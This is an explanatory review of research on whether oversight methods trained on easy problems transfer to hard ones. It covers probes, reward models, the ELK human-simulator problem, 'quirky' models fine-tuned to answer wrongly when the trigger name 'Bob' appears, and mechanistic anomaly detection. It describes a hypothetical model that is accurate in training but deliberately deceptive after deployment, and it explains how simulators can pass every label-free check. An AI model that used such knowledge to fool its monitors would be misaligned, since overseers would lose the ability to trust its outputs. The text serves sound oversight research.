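# Internal evidence that methods trained on easy problems work the same way on hard ones

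## Training on easy problems, judging hard ones, and looking inside the model

Easy-to-hard generalization is the ability of a machine learning model trained only on easy problems to do well on hard ones. It matters for the oversight of AI systems because people can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones only up to some level of difficulty. Past that level they have no trustworthy labels (judgments of whether an answer is correct), so they cannot train a system on correct answers or score its answers. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem. One proposed way around it is to train a checking method on problems that people can label, use it on problems they cannot, and inspect the network's internals for evidence that the method works the same way on both.

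A reward model for mathematics is a network that receives a problem and a proposed solution and outputs a score meant to be higher for better solutions. A developer might train one on thousands of school-level solutions graded by teachers, then give it proofs of research-level claims, some of which no mathematician has checked. The model outputs a score for each proof, as it would for any text, but nobody has an answer key to check the scores against.

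Labels become unreliable well before the research frontier. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates as high as 40% for physics PhD students and PhD holders on sufficiently specialized physics questions, even though those questions have objective answers. Automatic checks have limits too. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), programs that use fixed rules to compare a final answer with a reference answer fail when the answer is a complex mathematical object. Models trained with these checks scored 39.63 after training on easy-to-verify problems and 35.67 after training on hard-to-verify ones. The paper attributes the difference to more accurate rewards on the easy-to-verify problems.

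Here, an easy item is an input that people can reliably label correctly, and a hard item is one that they can't. An easy-trained method uses training labels only from easy items.

### Activations, probes and reward models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each token position, and later layers use these activations as input. In Llama-2-70b, the open model Hase and colleagues used for most of their results, each activation has 8,192 entries.

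Single entries seldom correspond to anything a person would recognize, but combinations of them often do. Hase gave Filan an example from image recognition in the podcast interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Researchers run images with and without stripes through a network, collect the activations, and fit a small classifier to separate the two groups. In a strong enough network, they often find a direction in activation space that measures how stripy the image is.

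A classifier of this kind is a probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries,

$$f(z; w) = w^{\top} z,$$

where $z$ is the activation and $w$ the list of weights that training adjusts. The weight vector $w$ is the probe's direction. For multiple-choice questions, Hase and colleagues computed one activation vector for each answer choice, scored every vector with the same $w$, and took the choice with the highest score as the prediction.

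Researchers often measure a probe's quality by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive example (such as a true statement) a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can have an AUROC of 1 on hard items and still misclassify many of them if all their scores fall on one side of the threshold that its users chose using easy items.

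Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a narrower set of data. Developers fine-tune a policy, which is the model that produces answers. To make a reward model, they similarly fine-tune a language model after adding a scalar head, a final component that turns an activation into one number. In its simplest form, the head is a linear probe. Unlike probe training, reward-model training usually also changes the layers below the head, so the activations change along with the direction used to read them.

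Suppose now that someone has trained a probe on easy items and obtained a direction $w_{\text{easy}}$. Applied to hard items exactly as it stands, it is a frozen probe. If the researcher has labels for some hard items, she can also train a new probe on those and obtain $w_{\text{hard}}$, a refitted probe. Comparing the two on hard items separates two kinds of failure. When the refitted probe does well and the frozen one badly, the activations do contain the information, but along a direction that the easy items did not pick out. When both do badly, the information is missing from that layer or a linear probe cannot extract it. (Hase and colleagues use the word "frozen" for the language model under the probe, whose weights they left alone.)

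A probe refitted on hard problems is a good standard of comparison only when its labels are clean. Hase and colleagues tested this with linear probes on science questions, deliberately corrupting the training labels at twice the rate for hard items as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the probe trained on easy items did better on hard questions than the probe trained on hard items.

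### The behavioral record

The main experiment of Hase and colleagues compared three versions of a model on the same hard test questions: one that had seen easy training examples, one that had seen hard ones, and one that had seen none. They summarized the comparison as the supervision gap recovered,

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on hard questions. If a model answers 50% correctly with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, the SGR is 80%. The questions came from grade-school science, high-school and college science, multi-step trivia and arithmetic word problems. With ten or fewer solved examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every main measure of hardness.

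Some of those point estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval was 0.96 ± 0.10 for science questions split by grade level, 0.97 ± 0.59 for college questions, and 0.72 ± 0.93 for multi-step trivia. The last is compatible with no transfer. The ratio becomes unstable when training on hard problems helps little, because its denominator is then close to zero. The SGR was also lower when the gap in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

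Hase and colleagues' explanation is that the model acquired the relevant knowledge in its original training, and that easy examples elicit it "in a hardness-invariant way". They suggest that the examples may lead the model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness, which later work on truth directions studies. They also tried prompts with trivially simple questions, such as how many legs a dog normally has. Hase told Filan that these prompts accounted for roughly half of the effect, though the results were noisy. He interprets this to mean that easy examples partly cue the model to be truthful and partly indicate which subject it is dealing with.

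In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a case closer to the running example. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset, which sorts competition problems into five levels of difficulty, and used them on levels 4 and 5. For instance, they sampled many solutions to a problem and gave each solution's final answer a vote weighted by its reward score. This beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones. They concluded that evaluators transfer from easy to hard problems better than generators do.

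Sun and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy so that its answers earn higher scores. Accuracy improved much less on hard problems than on easy ones. In one setting, it rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems and from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones; in another, from 44.1% to 53.8% and from 14.9% to 16.0%. Going by the dataset's proportions, roughly 270 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the gains on hard problems amount to about seven problems and about three. With a different training algorithm, hard accuracy was 16.0% after training on easy questions alone, but 10.7% when they added hard questions that only the easy-trained reward model could score. The reward models' usefulness in ranking finished solutions did not carry over reliably to training.

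A less favorable picture comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They graded difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question, between 4,354 and 5,870 models depending on the dataset. For this they used the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, in which the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

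$$P(r_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

with $\theta_j$ the ability of the model and $\beta_i$ the difficulty of the question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together gave every question a value of $\beta$, and Kordi and colleagues cut each of six datasets into ten equal bins by that value. They then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared the results with the same model before fine-tuning.

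Transfer was strongest between neighboring bins and weakened with distance, in some cases leaving the model less accurate than it was before tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few bins, but its accuracy fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale upward. On grade-school science, almost no training bin helped any test bin. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen models showed moderate transfer and Llama models hardly any.

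Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard transfer, mainly because it used human measures of difficulty and coarse splits. That is plausible, but the two studies also measure different quantities. The SGR compares easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain over no training. On a dataset where fine-tuning hardly helps, easy data can work exactly as well as hard data while both produce gains near zero. The amount of training also differed. Hase and colleagues mostly put a handful of examples in a prompt, while Kordi and colleagues updated all of a model's weights over five passes through the data. The two studies agree on the effect of distance, which is their most relevant finding for a reward model trained on school exercises and applied to research proofs, a wider gap than either study tested.

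### What counts as hard

Researchers define difficulty in three main ways. Some definitions rely on human judgment: school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, or the kind of thinking a question demands, from recall to evaluation. Others count something in the problem or its solution, such as words or reasoning steps. The rest are based on which problems models get wrong, as Rasch difficulty is.

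Measures of difficulty often disagree. Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations among their seven measures. Hase told Filan that exam writers need easy and hard questions within every grade to rank students, so expert ratings are nearly independent of grade by design. Kordi and colleagues found that most correlations between human measures and model failure were below 0.3. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model failure at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and at −0.08 in MATH, but they used only the level 5 problems of MATH, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. A third-grade question about a ball pushed in the direction it is already rolling fell in their hardest bin, and a college question on classifying an enzyme fell in the easiest.

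None of these definitions quite fits oversight, where the hard items are those that people cannot label, including the ones a model may well be getting right. Any teacher can label the question about the ball, so it is easy in this sense no matter how many models miss it.

### From accuracy to mechanism

All three studies needed known answers to their hard items to measure accuracy. Hase told Filan that the method uses hard questions "that we secretly know the label to" as a stand-in for questions that are really hard to label, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to cases such as unsolved scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions and answers in their original training, whereas a model cannot have memorized a published answer to an unsolved problem.

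A further difficulty is that "hardness-invariant" describes what happens inside the model, while accuracy figures measure only its outputs. Suppose two reward models have the same AUROC on school mathematics. One computes whether each step follows from the last. The other responds to features that tend to go with good grades, such as standard notation and complete sentences, or predicts what a human grader would accept. The two might also perform equally well on competition problems. But they would score a polished research proof with a gap in it differently, and nobody would have a label to show which score was right.

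The proposal to look inside the model relies on activations, which, unlike labels, are available for every input. A researcher first works out which features and computations produce the method's output on easy items. She then runs hard items through the same network and checks whether the same ones produce the output there. For the reward model, this could mean finding a direction that tracks whether a step in a school solution is valid, altering the activations along that direction while the network processes a research proof, and checking whether the score changes as it did for the school solutions. She can do all of this without knowing whether the proof is correct.

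Work on mechanistic anomaly detection addresses a closely related problem, which is how to tell whether normal or anomalous internal mechanisms produced a model's output. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) observe that labels can often confirm an output but cannot reliably show which kind of mechanism produced it. Their method measures how well a set of trusted examples can explain the model's output on a new input, and it flags the input when the examples fail to explain the output.

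Even if such a check shows that the reward model works exactly the same way on research proofs as on school exercises, the model may still score the proofs badly. If it measures how tidily work is presented, it will do so at both levels, but its scores will look like good grading only on school exercises, where tidy work is usually correct.

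## The argument from an unchanged mechanism to a right answer

Someone who trusts an easy-trained method on hard items because its internals look the same there is relying on four premises.

1. The method gives right answers on easy items.
2. It does so because of a mechanism $M$, a chain of internal variables and operations that leads from the input to the output.
3. $M$ also produces the method's answers on hard items.
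4. $M$ gives right answers wherever it runs.

Labels on easy items can establish the first premise, and internal tests can support the second and third. The fourth premise concerns how $M$ relates to the facts that the questions are about, and comparing easy runs with hard runs provides no evidence about that. For example, a reward model that measures tidiness can satisfy the first three premises and fail the fourth.

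Sometimes people can establish the fourth premise by understanding $M$. If a network's mechanism for adding numbers were the column method taught in school, a mathematician could prove that the method works for numbers of any length, and the internal comparison would only have to show that the network still uses it on long numbers. Nobody has a comparable proof for the mechanism a reward model uses to score a research proof.

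The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* makes a similar argument about a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. On trusted data, a diamond keeps appearing on camera because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. This is the "normal reason" for the prediction, and one checks whether it still applies on a new input. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the images stay the same but the explanation fails, because the atoms have changed. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a similar test. The researcher finds features of the activations that explain why a model earns high reward on trusted data, then uses only those features to predict its reward on a new input. If the model earns a high reward that these features don't predict, she flags its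 behavior on that input as anomalous.

The Alignment Research Center suggests that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, then plausibly nobody has stolen it. This is the fourth premise again, and whether it holds depends on how the model makes its predictions. A very simple predictor might just use the rule that objects persist. After the swap, it would still predict a diamond on camera for the same reason as before, even though the diamond was gone.

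### Four senses of "unchanged"

The third premise is vague unless we define what it means for $M$ to be the same on hard items. Researchers test at least four definitions, which make for progressively stronger claims about the computation.

The weakest claim is that the activations for hard items lie in the same region as those for easy items. *Mahalanobis distance* is a common measure of this:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

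Here $x$ is the vector for a new item, $\mu$ is the mean of the vectors for easy items and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. An item's distance is large if it differs from the mean in a direction in which easy items hardly vary. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses this distance as an anomaly score, with vectors made up of the outputs of probes at all the layers. But an item's location is a poor guide to how the model processed it because, as the Alignment Research Center points out, a model can handle an unusual input normally and an ordinary-looking input abnormally.

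A second claim is that the direction separating true from false statements on easy items still separates them on hard ones. Experimenters check this by scoring a frozen probe against hidden labels. Without labels, a researcher can see at most that the scores on hard items still form two groups, but can't tell whether those groups are the true and false statements. Even with labels, the test shows only that the information is present along that direction, and the model may not use it to produce its output.

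The third, causal claim is that the same variable still determines the output. A researcher can test this with an *interchange intervention*, which copies part of the activations from one input's run into another's. For instance, she could copy the value of the step-validity direction from a school solution with an invalid step into the run on a research proof and see whether the score drops. But the test doesn't show how the network computes that variable itself. The network might check the logic of a school solution but rely on familiar phrases in a research proof, and store the result in the same place both times.

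The strongest claim is that the whole computation is the same, including those earlier steps. This is too strict if taken literally, because a proof with forty steps needs more processing than one with four. A researcher therefore has to choose a level of description at which the two computations can count as the same, such as "checks each step against the previous ones".

Whether a mechanism counts as unchanged can depend on how finely it is described. The Alignment Research Center discusses an imaginary model that wants to maximize the number of paperclips. In training, it predicts videos accurately because it concludes that it needs to do so to survive. Once deployed, it gives deliberately false predictions. Described coarsely, the mechanism is the same both times, since the model chooses the output that leads to the most paperclips. The Center hopes that a finer description will distinguish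 the two cases. In training, the outputs vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be accurate stays fixed. In deployment, they vary with its strategy. A method that attributes the variation to its sources might therefore detect the difference. Keenan and colleagues avoid choosing variables by using influence functions, which measure how far the model's behavior on two inputs depends on the same parameters.

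The four claims don't form a strict hierarchy. For example, a network may use the same variable in the same way on an item whose activations lie far outside the easy region.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The standard example of two mechanisms that agree on easy items comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that the Alignment Research Center's argument about normal reasons follows up. An AI system operates the locks and other equipment of a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a video and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The developers add a *reporter*, an output component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people know what happened, and hope that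 it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

To make the case concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and it lets a reasoner infer unobserved variables from observed ones. The two nets may have different variables. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space.

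One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, converts the values that the predictor has inferred into values of the human variables. It could search the points in space for the diamond and report its location. The other, the *human simulator*, uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. If the predictor has inferred that a robber put a fake in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there, because that is what the person would think.

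In the training scenes, people draw the right conclusions, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same training loss. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. Both reporters use the same procedure on hard scenes as on easy ones, so both count as having an unchanged mechanism.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. The model may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem assumes an evaluator that never errs on the training distributions but does err on some other distribution. If the training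 strategy doesn't favor some optimal agents over others, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't cover strategies that choose between agents by their internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

They also distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. The two coincide when the agent is capable enough and in a position to work out the answer. So the fourth premise can fail even for a direct translator. If a language model is mistaken about a research problem, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will give the wrong answer.

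### A steady mechanism that is wrong

Suppose a network contains a feature for what a careful judge would say, and a method trained on easy problems outputs that feature. If the feature matches the truth on 99% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, the method gets 10 out of 1,000 easy items wrong and 400 out of 1,000 hard ones.

Nothing in the network has to change between the two sets. The activations can lie in the same region, and the scores can fall into the same two groups, which now separate what the judge would accept from what it would reject. The network computes the feature in the same way, and copying the feature from one run into another changes the output exactly as before. The method therefore passes every test that needs no hard labels. Scoring a frozen probe against hidden labels would reveal the 60%, but anyone who has those labels can measure the method's accuracy without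 looking inside the network. Later experiments show that real probes can fail in this way too.

If the judge also supplied the training labels, its errors on 1% of the easy items lead training to favor the judge feature, which agrees with all 1,000 labels, over a feature for truth, which agrees with only 990. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about human mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Real networks are never optimal under all conditions, so such mistakes push them toward becoming evaluation simulators but don't guarantee it.

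A small Bayesian calculation shows how much evidence a passed test provides. Suppose a researcher considers three hypotheses about a method: it uses a stable mechanism that tracks the truth, it uses a stable mechanism that simulates a judge, or it switches to a different mechanism on hard items. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of passing | Product | Posterior |
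|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable truth-tracker | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Stable simulator | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Switching mechanism | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.69, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The test has counted heavily against switching. But the odds of the truth-tracker against the simulator are still 5:2, because both hypotheses predicted a pass equally well. The simulator is now more probable than it was before the test, since it gained a share of the probability that the switching hypothesis lost.

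A second, independent pass on the same kind of test would change the probabilities to 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, but no number of passes could raise the truth-tracker above 5/7, or about 0.71. A failed test would change the researcher's probabilities more than a passed one, cutting the truth-tracker from 0.5 to 0.16 and raising the switching hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.77.

To shift the 5:2 odds, she needs evidence that is more likely under one of the stable hypotheses than the other. Items that the judge gets wrong but someone else knows the answer to would provide it. Christiano and colleagues consider making such items by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the scenes herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and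 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers in training, while the direct translator doesn't.

But a third reporter also fits the data. It reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, like an observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities, and it answers correctly whenever people could understand the operator's trick. It would fail when the AI system exploited a fact about transistors that people don't know. Christiano and colleagues go through several richer kinds of training data and find a reporter like this for each. The new data usefully rule out the crude simulator, but they barely change the odds between the direct translator and a sufficiently good simulator.

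### Classifiers that behave identically

Some interpretability researchers study how to tell apart mechanisms that no available label can separate, a problem known as discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers. The researcher receives two classifiers that agree on all the labeled data and has to identify the one that works in the intended way, which will be more accurate on the full range of inputs. She may examine their activations but may not use labels for any input on which they disagree. In the hard version of the problem she doesn't see such inputs, and in a relaxed version she sees them without labels.

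This is the basic reason to look inside the model. Without internal evidence, we can rely only on a prior expectation that training tends to produce the good classifier, and we have reason to doubt that because training could produce the human simulator instead.

It is a weaker case for tests of sameness in particular. Both classifiers may work the same way on hard items as on easy ones, so comparing each with itself doesn't help the researcher tell them apart. She has to find out what their features represent. In favorable cases she can, as when researchers found that a classifier meant to recognize professions relied mostly on features for gender. But a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to experts" are much harder to tell apart. Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, and on easy items the same inputs activate both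 features, so the interpretation is ambiguous in the same way as the classifier's behavior.

A feature's role in the rest of the network may help distinguish a classifier that reports what the cameras show from one that reports where the diamond is. The first has to depend on variables about the cameras for every input, while the second may not. This evidence does bear on the fourth premise, because it concerns what the mechanism responds to in the world.

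### Right answers from a changed mechanism

A network can also answer hard items correctly using features it did not use on easy ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a mathematical model of weak-to-strong generalization in which this happens. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model.

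Each input in their model has three patches. Two contain signals that depend on the label and one contains random noise. An easy signal is a fixed vector for each label. A hard signal is a vector $\nu$ that can appear with either sign, and both signs indicate the same label. Some inputs have only easy signals, some have only hard signals and some have one of each.

The weak model is linear and applies one weight vector to every patch. If it responds positively to $\nu$, it must respond negatively to $-\nu$, so on hard-only inputs it is wrong exactly half the time, whatever its weights. It labels the other two kinds of input almost perfectly by using the easy signal. The strong model has two layers and many filters, each of which passes on positive responses and sets negative ones to zero. One filter can respond to $\nu$ and another to $-\nu$.

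When an input contains both signals, the weak model labels it correctly because of the easy one, and the strong model can learn to connect the hard one with that label. The strong model then classifies hard-only inputs correctly. Deleting the easy signals from the data would leave it with no basis for classifying easy-only inputs but would not affect its answers on hard-only ones. A test for reliance on the same features would therefore detect a change between the two kinds of input, even though the strong model classifies both correctly.

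This outcome depends on the amount of data. Oh and colleagues ran a simulation with 40% easy-only inputs, 30% hard-only and 30% with both. The weak model reached 85.1% accuracy, as expected if it guessed on the hard-only inputs and got nearly everything else right. With 75 training inputs, the strong model fitted all the weak labels and did no better than the weak model on new inputs. With 2,000, it did better than the weak model. With 20,000, it became nearly perfect early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the wrong labels too. On images of handwritten digits, some dimmed to make them hard, the strong model made a small gain with 1,000 inputs, scoring 88.3% against the weak model's 85.9%. With 500 inputs it did worse than the weak model, scoring 84.6% against 86.1%.

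The strong model's training data included hard-only inputs, with labels no better than coin flips, so it isn't strictly an easy-trained method. But it learned the hard signal from items that a limited labeler gets right. Easy-trained methods could learn the same way wherever some easy items contain features that matter on hard ones. The switching hypothesis in the Bayesian example therefore includes mechanisms that switch to something that works. So a failed test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the answers are wrong.

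Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that representations can predict something about errors without labels. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed activations, and compare a strong model trained on a weak model's labels with the same model trained on true ones. The average squared difference between the two models' predictions is approximately

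$$\left\lVert P_s (I - P_w)\, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\, y \right\rVert^2,$$

where $y$ is the list of true labels for $n$ items. The matrix $P_w$ keeps roughly the part of $y$ that the weak model can express with its main representations, so $(I - P_w)y$ is the part it misses. $P_s$ then keeps whatever the strong model can express of that. The strong model copies those of its supervisor's errors that fit its own representations, and the rest do no harm on new items.

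In a simple example, the true label is a random number $y$ with variance 1. The strong model represents $y$ exactly, while the weak model represents a mixture of $y$ and unrelated noise. If $y$ accounts for 60% of the mixture's variance, the weak model predicts $0.6y$ plus noise, with a mean squared error of 0.4. The strong model trained on these predictions has no reliable feature for the noise, so on new items it predicts only $0.6y$. This differs from the true label by $0.4y$, so its mean squared error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

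Researchers can estimate the size of the matrix $P_s(I - P_w)$ from activations alone, without the true labels that appear in the expression above. Xue and colleagues kept the strong model fixed and varied the weak one, using 150 small transformers to predict properties of molecules, 22 embedding models for text tasks, and 28 language models, also for text tasks. In all three settings, this label-free measure correlated strongly with the strong model's actual error. Among language models with smaller activations, the correlation was strong even though model size predicted the error poorly.

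The measure indicates which weak supervisor will lead to more errors, but not how many errors there will be. Xue and colleagues also drew their test items from the same distribution as their training items, so they didn't test a shift from easy to hard. And the gap between the two strong models is a good guide to error only if the strong model is close to right when it trains on true labels, which nobody can check on hard items without an answer key.

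## Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Testing whether a probe reads the truth from hard items requires known right answers and a model that represents those answers internally while giving different ones. Ordinary models seldom meet both requirements. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023, revised in 2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made suitable models by fine-tuning. A *quirky model* gives systematically wrong answers when the prompt contains a cue word and right answers otherwise. The cue in this study was the name "Bob", and prompts that called for right answers contained the name "Alice" instead.

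### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each question has a true label, which the model learns to give for Alice, and a label from a fallible rule, which it learns to give for Bob. Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero. For addition, he accepts a result if it is the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. To judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he checks whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". Like human rules of thumb, these rules are sometimes right, so Alice and Bob agree on many questions.

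Each dataset has its own measure of difficulty. For addition it is the size of the smaller number, for cities how few people live there, and for reading tasks how badly a family of other language models predicts the right answer. The easiest 25% of a dataset counts as easy and the hardest 25% as hard. Fine-tuning each of eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on every dataset produced 96 quirky models. The fine-tuning data included true labels, so the models had a chance to learn the right answers that probes were later used to detect.

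### From easy questions to hard ones

The experiments compared seven linear probing methods. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis are standard ways to fit a direction that separates true items from false ones. A difference-in-means probe subtracts the average activation for false items from the average for true ones. Two other methods applied logistic regression and difference-in-means to *contrast pairs*, in which the same question is followed by each of its two possible answers.

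The remaining two methods fit a direction to contrast pairs without using truth labels. Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one, with a penalty for assigning 0.5 to both. Contrastive Representation Clustering (CRC) takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true", so the experimenters chose the sign using labeled easy items.

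The main test applies a probe trained on Alice's easy items to Bob's hard items, without retraining it. The correct answer and the model's output coincide on Alice's easy items, so the probe could learn to track either one, but they differ on Bob's items. A probe that tracks the correct answer there is using information that doesn't depend on which persona is in the prompt.

Whether that happened depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer $l$ at which

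$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\bigl(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5\bigr),$$

where both AUROCs come from held-out items of the same kind as the training items. If the best layer reaches 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. Someone without labels for hard items could still apply this rule. But its justification is that middle layers had transferred better in these models and in earlier studies, and a user would have to assume that the same is true of a new model. How well a supervised probe did on easy items was not a reliable guide to whether it would transfer.

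To summarize the results, they calculated the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceil}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor comes from a probe that learned to predict Bob's labels from Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one that learned the true labels from Alice's prompts. The experimenters scored both against the truth on hard items. A PGR of 0 means that the tested probe is no better a guide to the truth than Bob is, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as a probe on the truthful persona. On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, so it recovered

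$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} = \frac{0.26}{0.34} \approx 0.76$$

of the gap, or 75% before rounding the averages. The same method recovered 89% when the experimenters trained and tested it on items of every difficulty.

Most of the missing quarter was still present in the activations. A probe refitted on Bob's prompts with true labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard items, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The frozen probe used an earlier layer, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the direction found from the easy items was close to the right one but slightly off.

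The results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The last column below is the AUROC that each PGR implies, calculated from the rounded figures for the best method.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | PGR | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Hemisphere | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
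| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −1.03 | 0.85 |

On modular addition, the probe has a respectable PGR but an AUROC only slightly better than guessing. The models could barely do the task even when answering as Alice, so there was little for the probe to recover. On subtraction, the models could do the task, but the probe still failed to recover about half of the gap.

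The models had trouble learning Bob's wrong answers on the capitals and book-authors datasets, so the floor was close to the ceiling and the PGR was meaningless. On book authors, where the floor and ceiling were both 0.64, the PGR of probes trained on Alice's easy items ranged from −19.47 for CRC to 5.38 for difference-in-means. The capitals probe, with an implied AUROC of 0.85, was only slightly worse than Bob.

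A probe's AUROC also needs a better baseline than 0.5. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes with random weights, flipped the sign of any that scored below 0.5 on Alice's easy items, and tested them on Bob's hard items. Directions that separated true from false reasonably well were fairly common. Choosing the sign is a small amount of training, and for some random directions it is enough to produce a reasonably good score. So a moderately good score on hard items is weak evidence that a training method has found a special "truth" direction.

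CCS and CRC don't need truth labels to fit a direction, so they can use unlabeled hard items, but they did much worse with them. Fitting CCS to all items instead of Alice's easy ones lowered its PGR on Bob's hard items from 0.54 to 0.15, and CRC's fell from 0.54 to 0.36, even though the experimenters used the true labels to choose the sign. Both methods were also sensitive to phrasing. In Mistral 7B, CCS fell from 0.67 to −0.01 when the questions came in many different wordings, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

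### Flagging unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, is less ambitious than using a probe to find the right answer. It aims only to flag outputs that don't arise for the normal reasons found on trusted items.

The proposal recommends backdoors as a test case. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean data and misbehaves on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. A detector has access only to clean data beforehand and must then recognize triggered inputs. Quirky models fit this description, with "Bob" as the trigger.

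The Alignment Research Center also considers what to do if the trusted data might contain a few bad cases. Suppose a model predicts that a diamond will appear safe for reason A in 60% of the trusted cases, reason B in 39.5% and reason C in 0.5%, and its developers are confident that tampering accounts for at most 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. A and B together cover 99.5%, so C might be tampering, and the method flags every new input for which the model relies on C. It never flags reliance on A or B, because every set that covers enough cases includes both.

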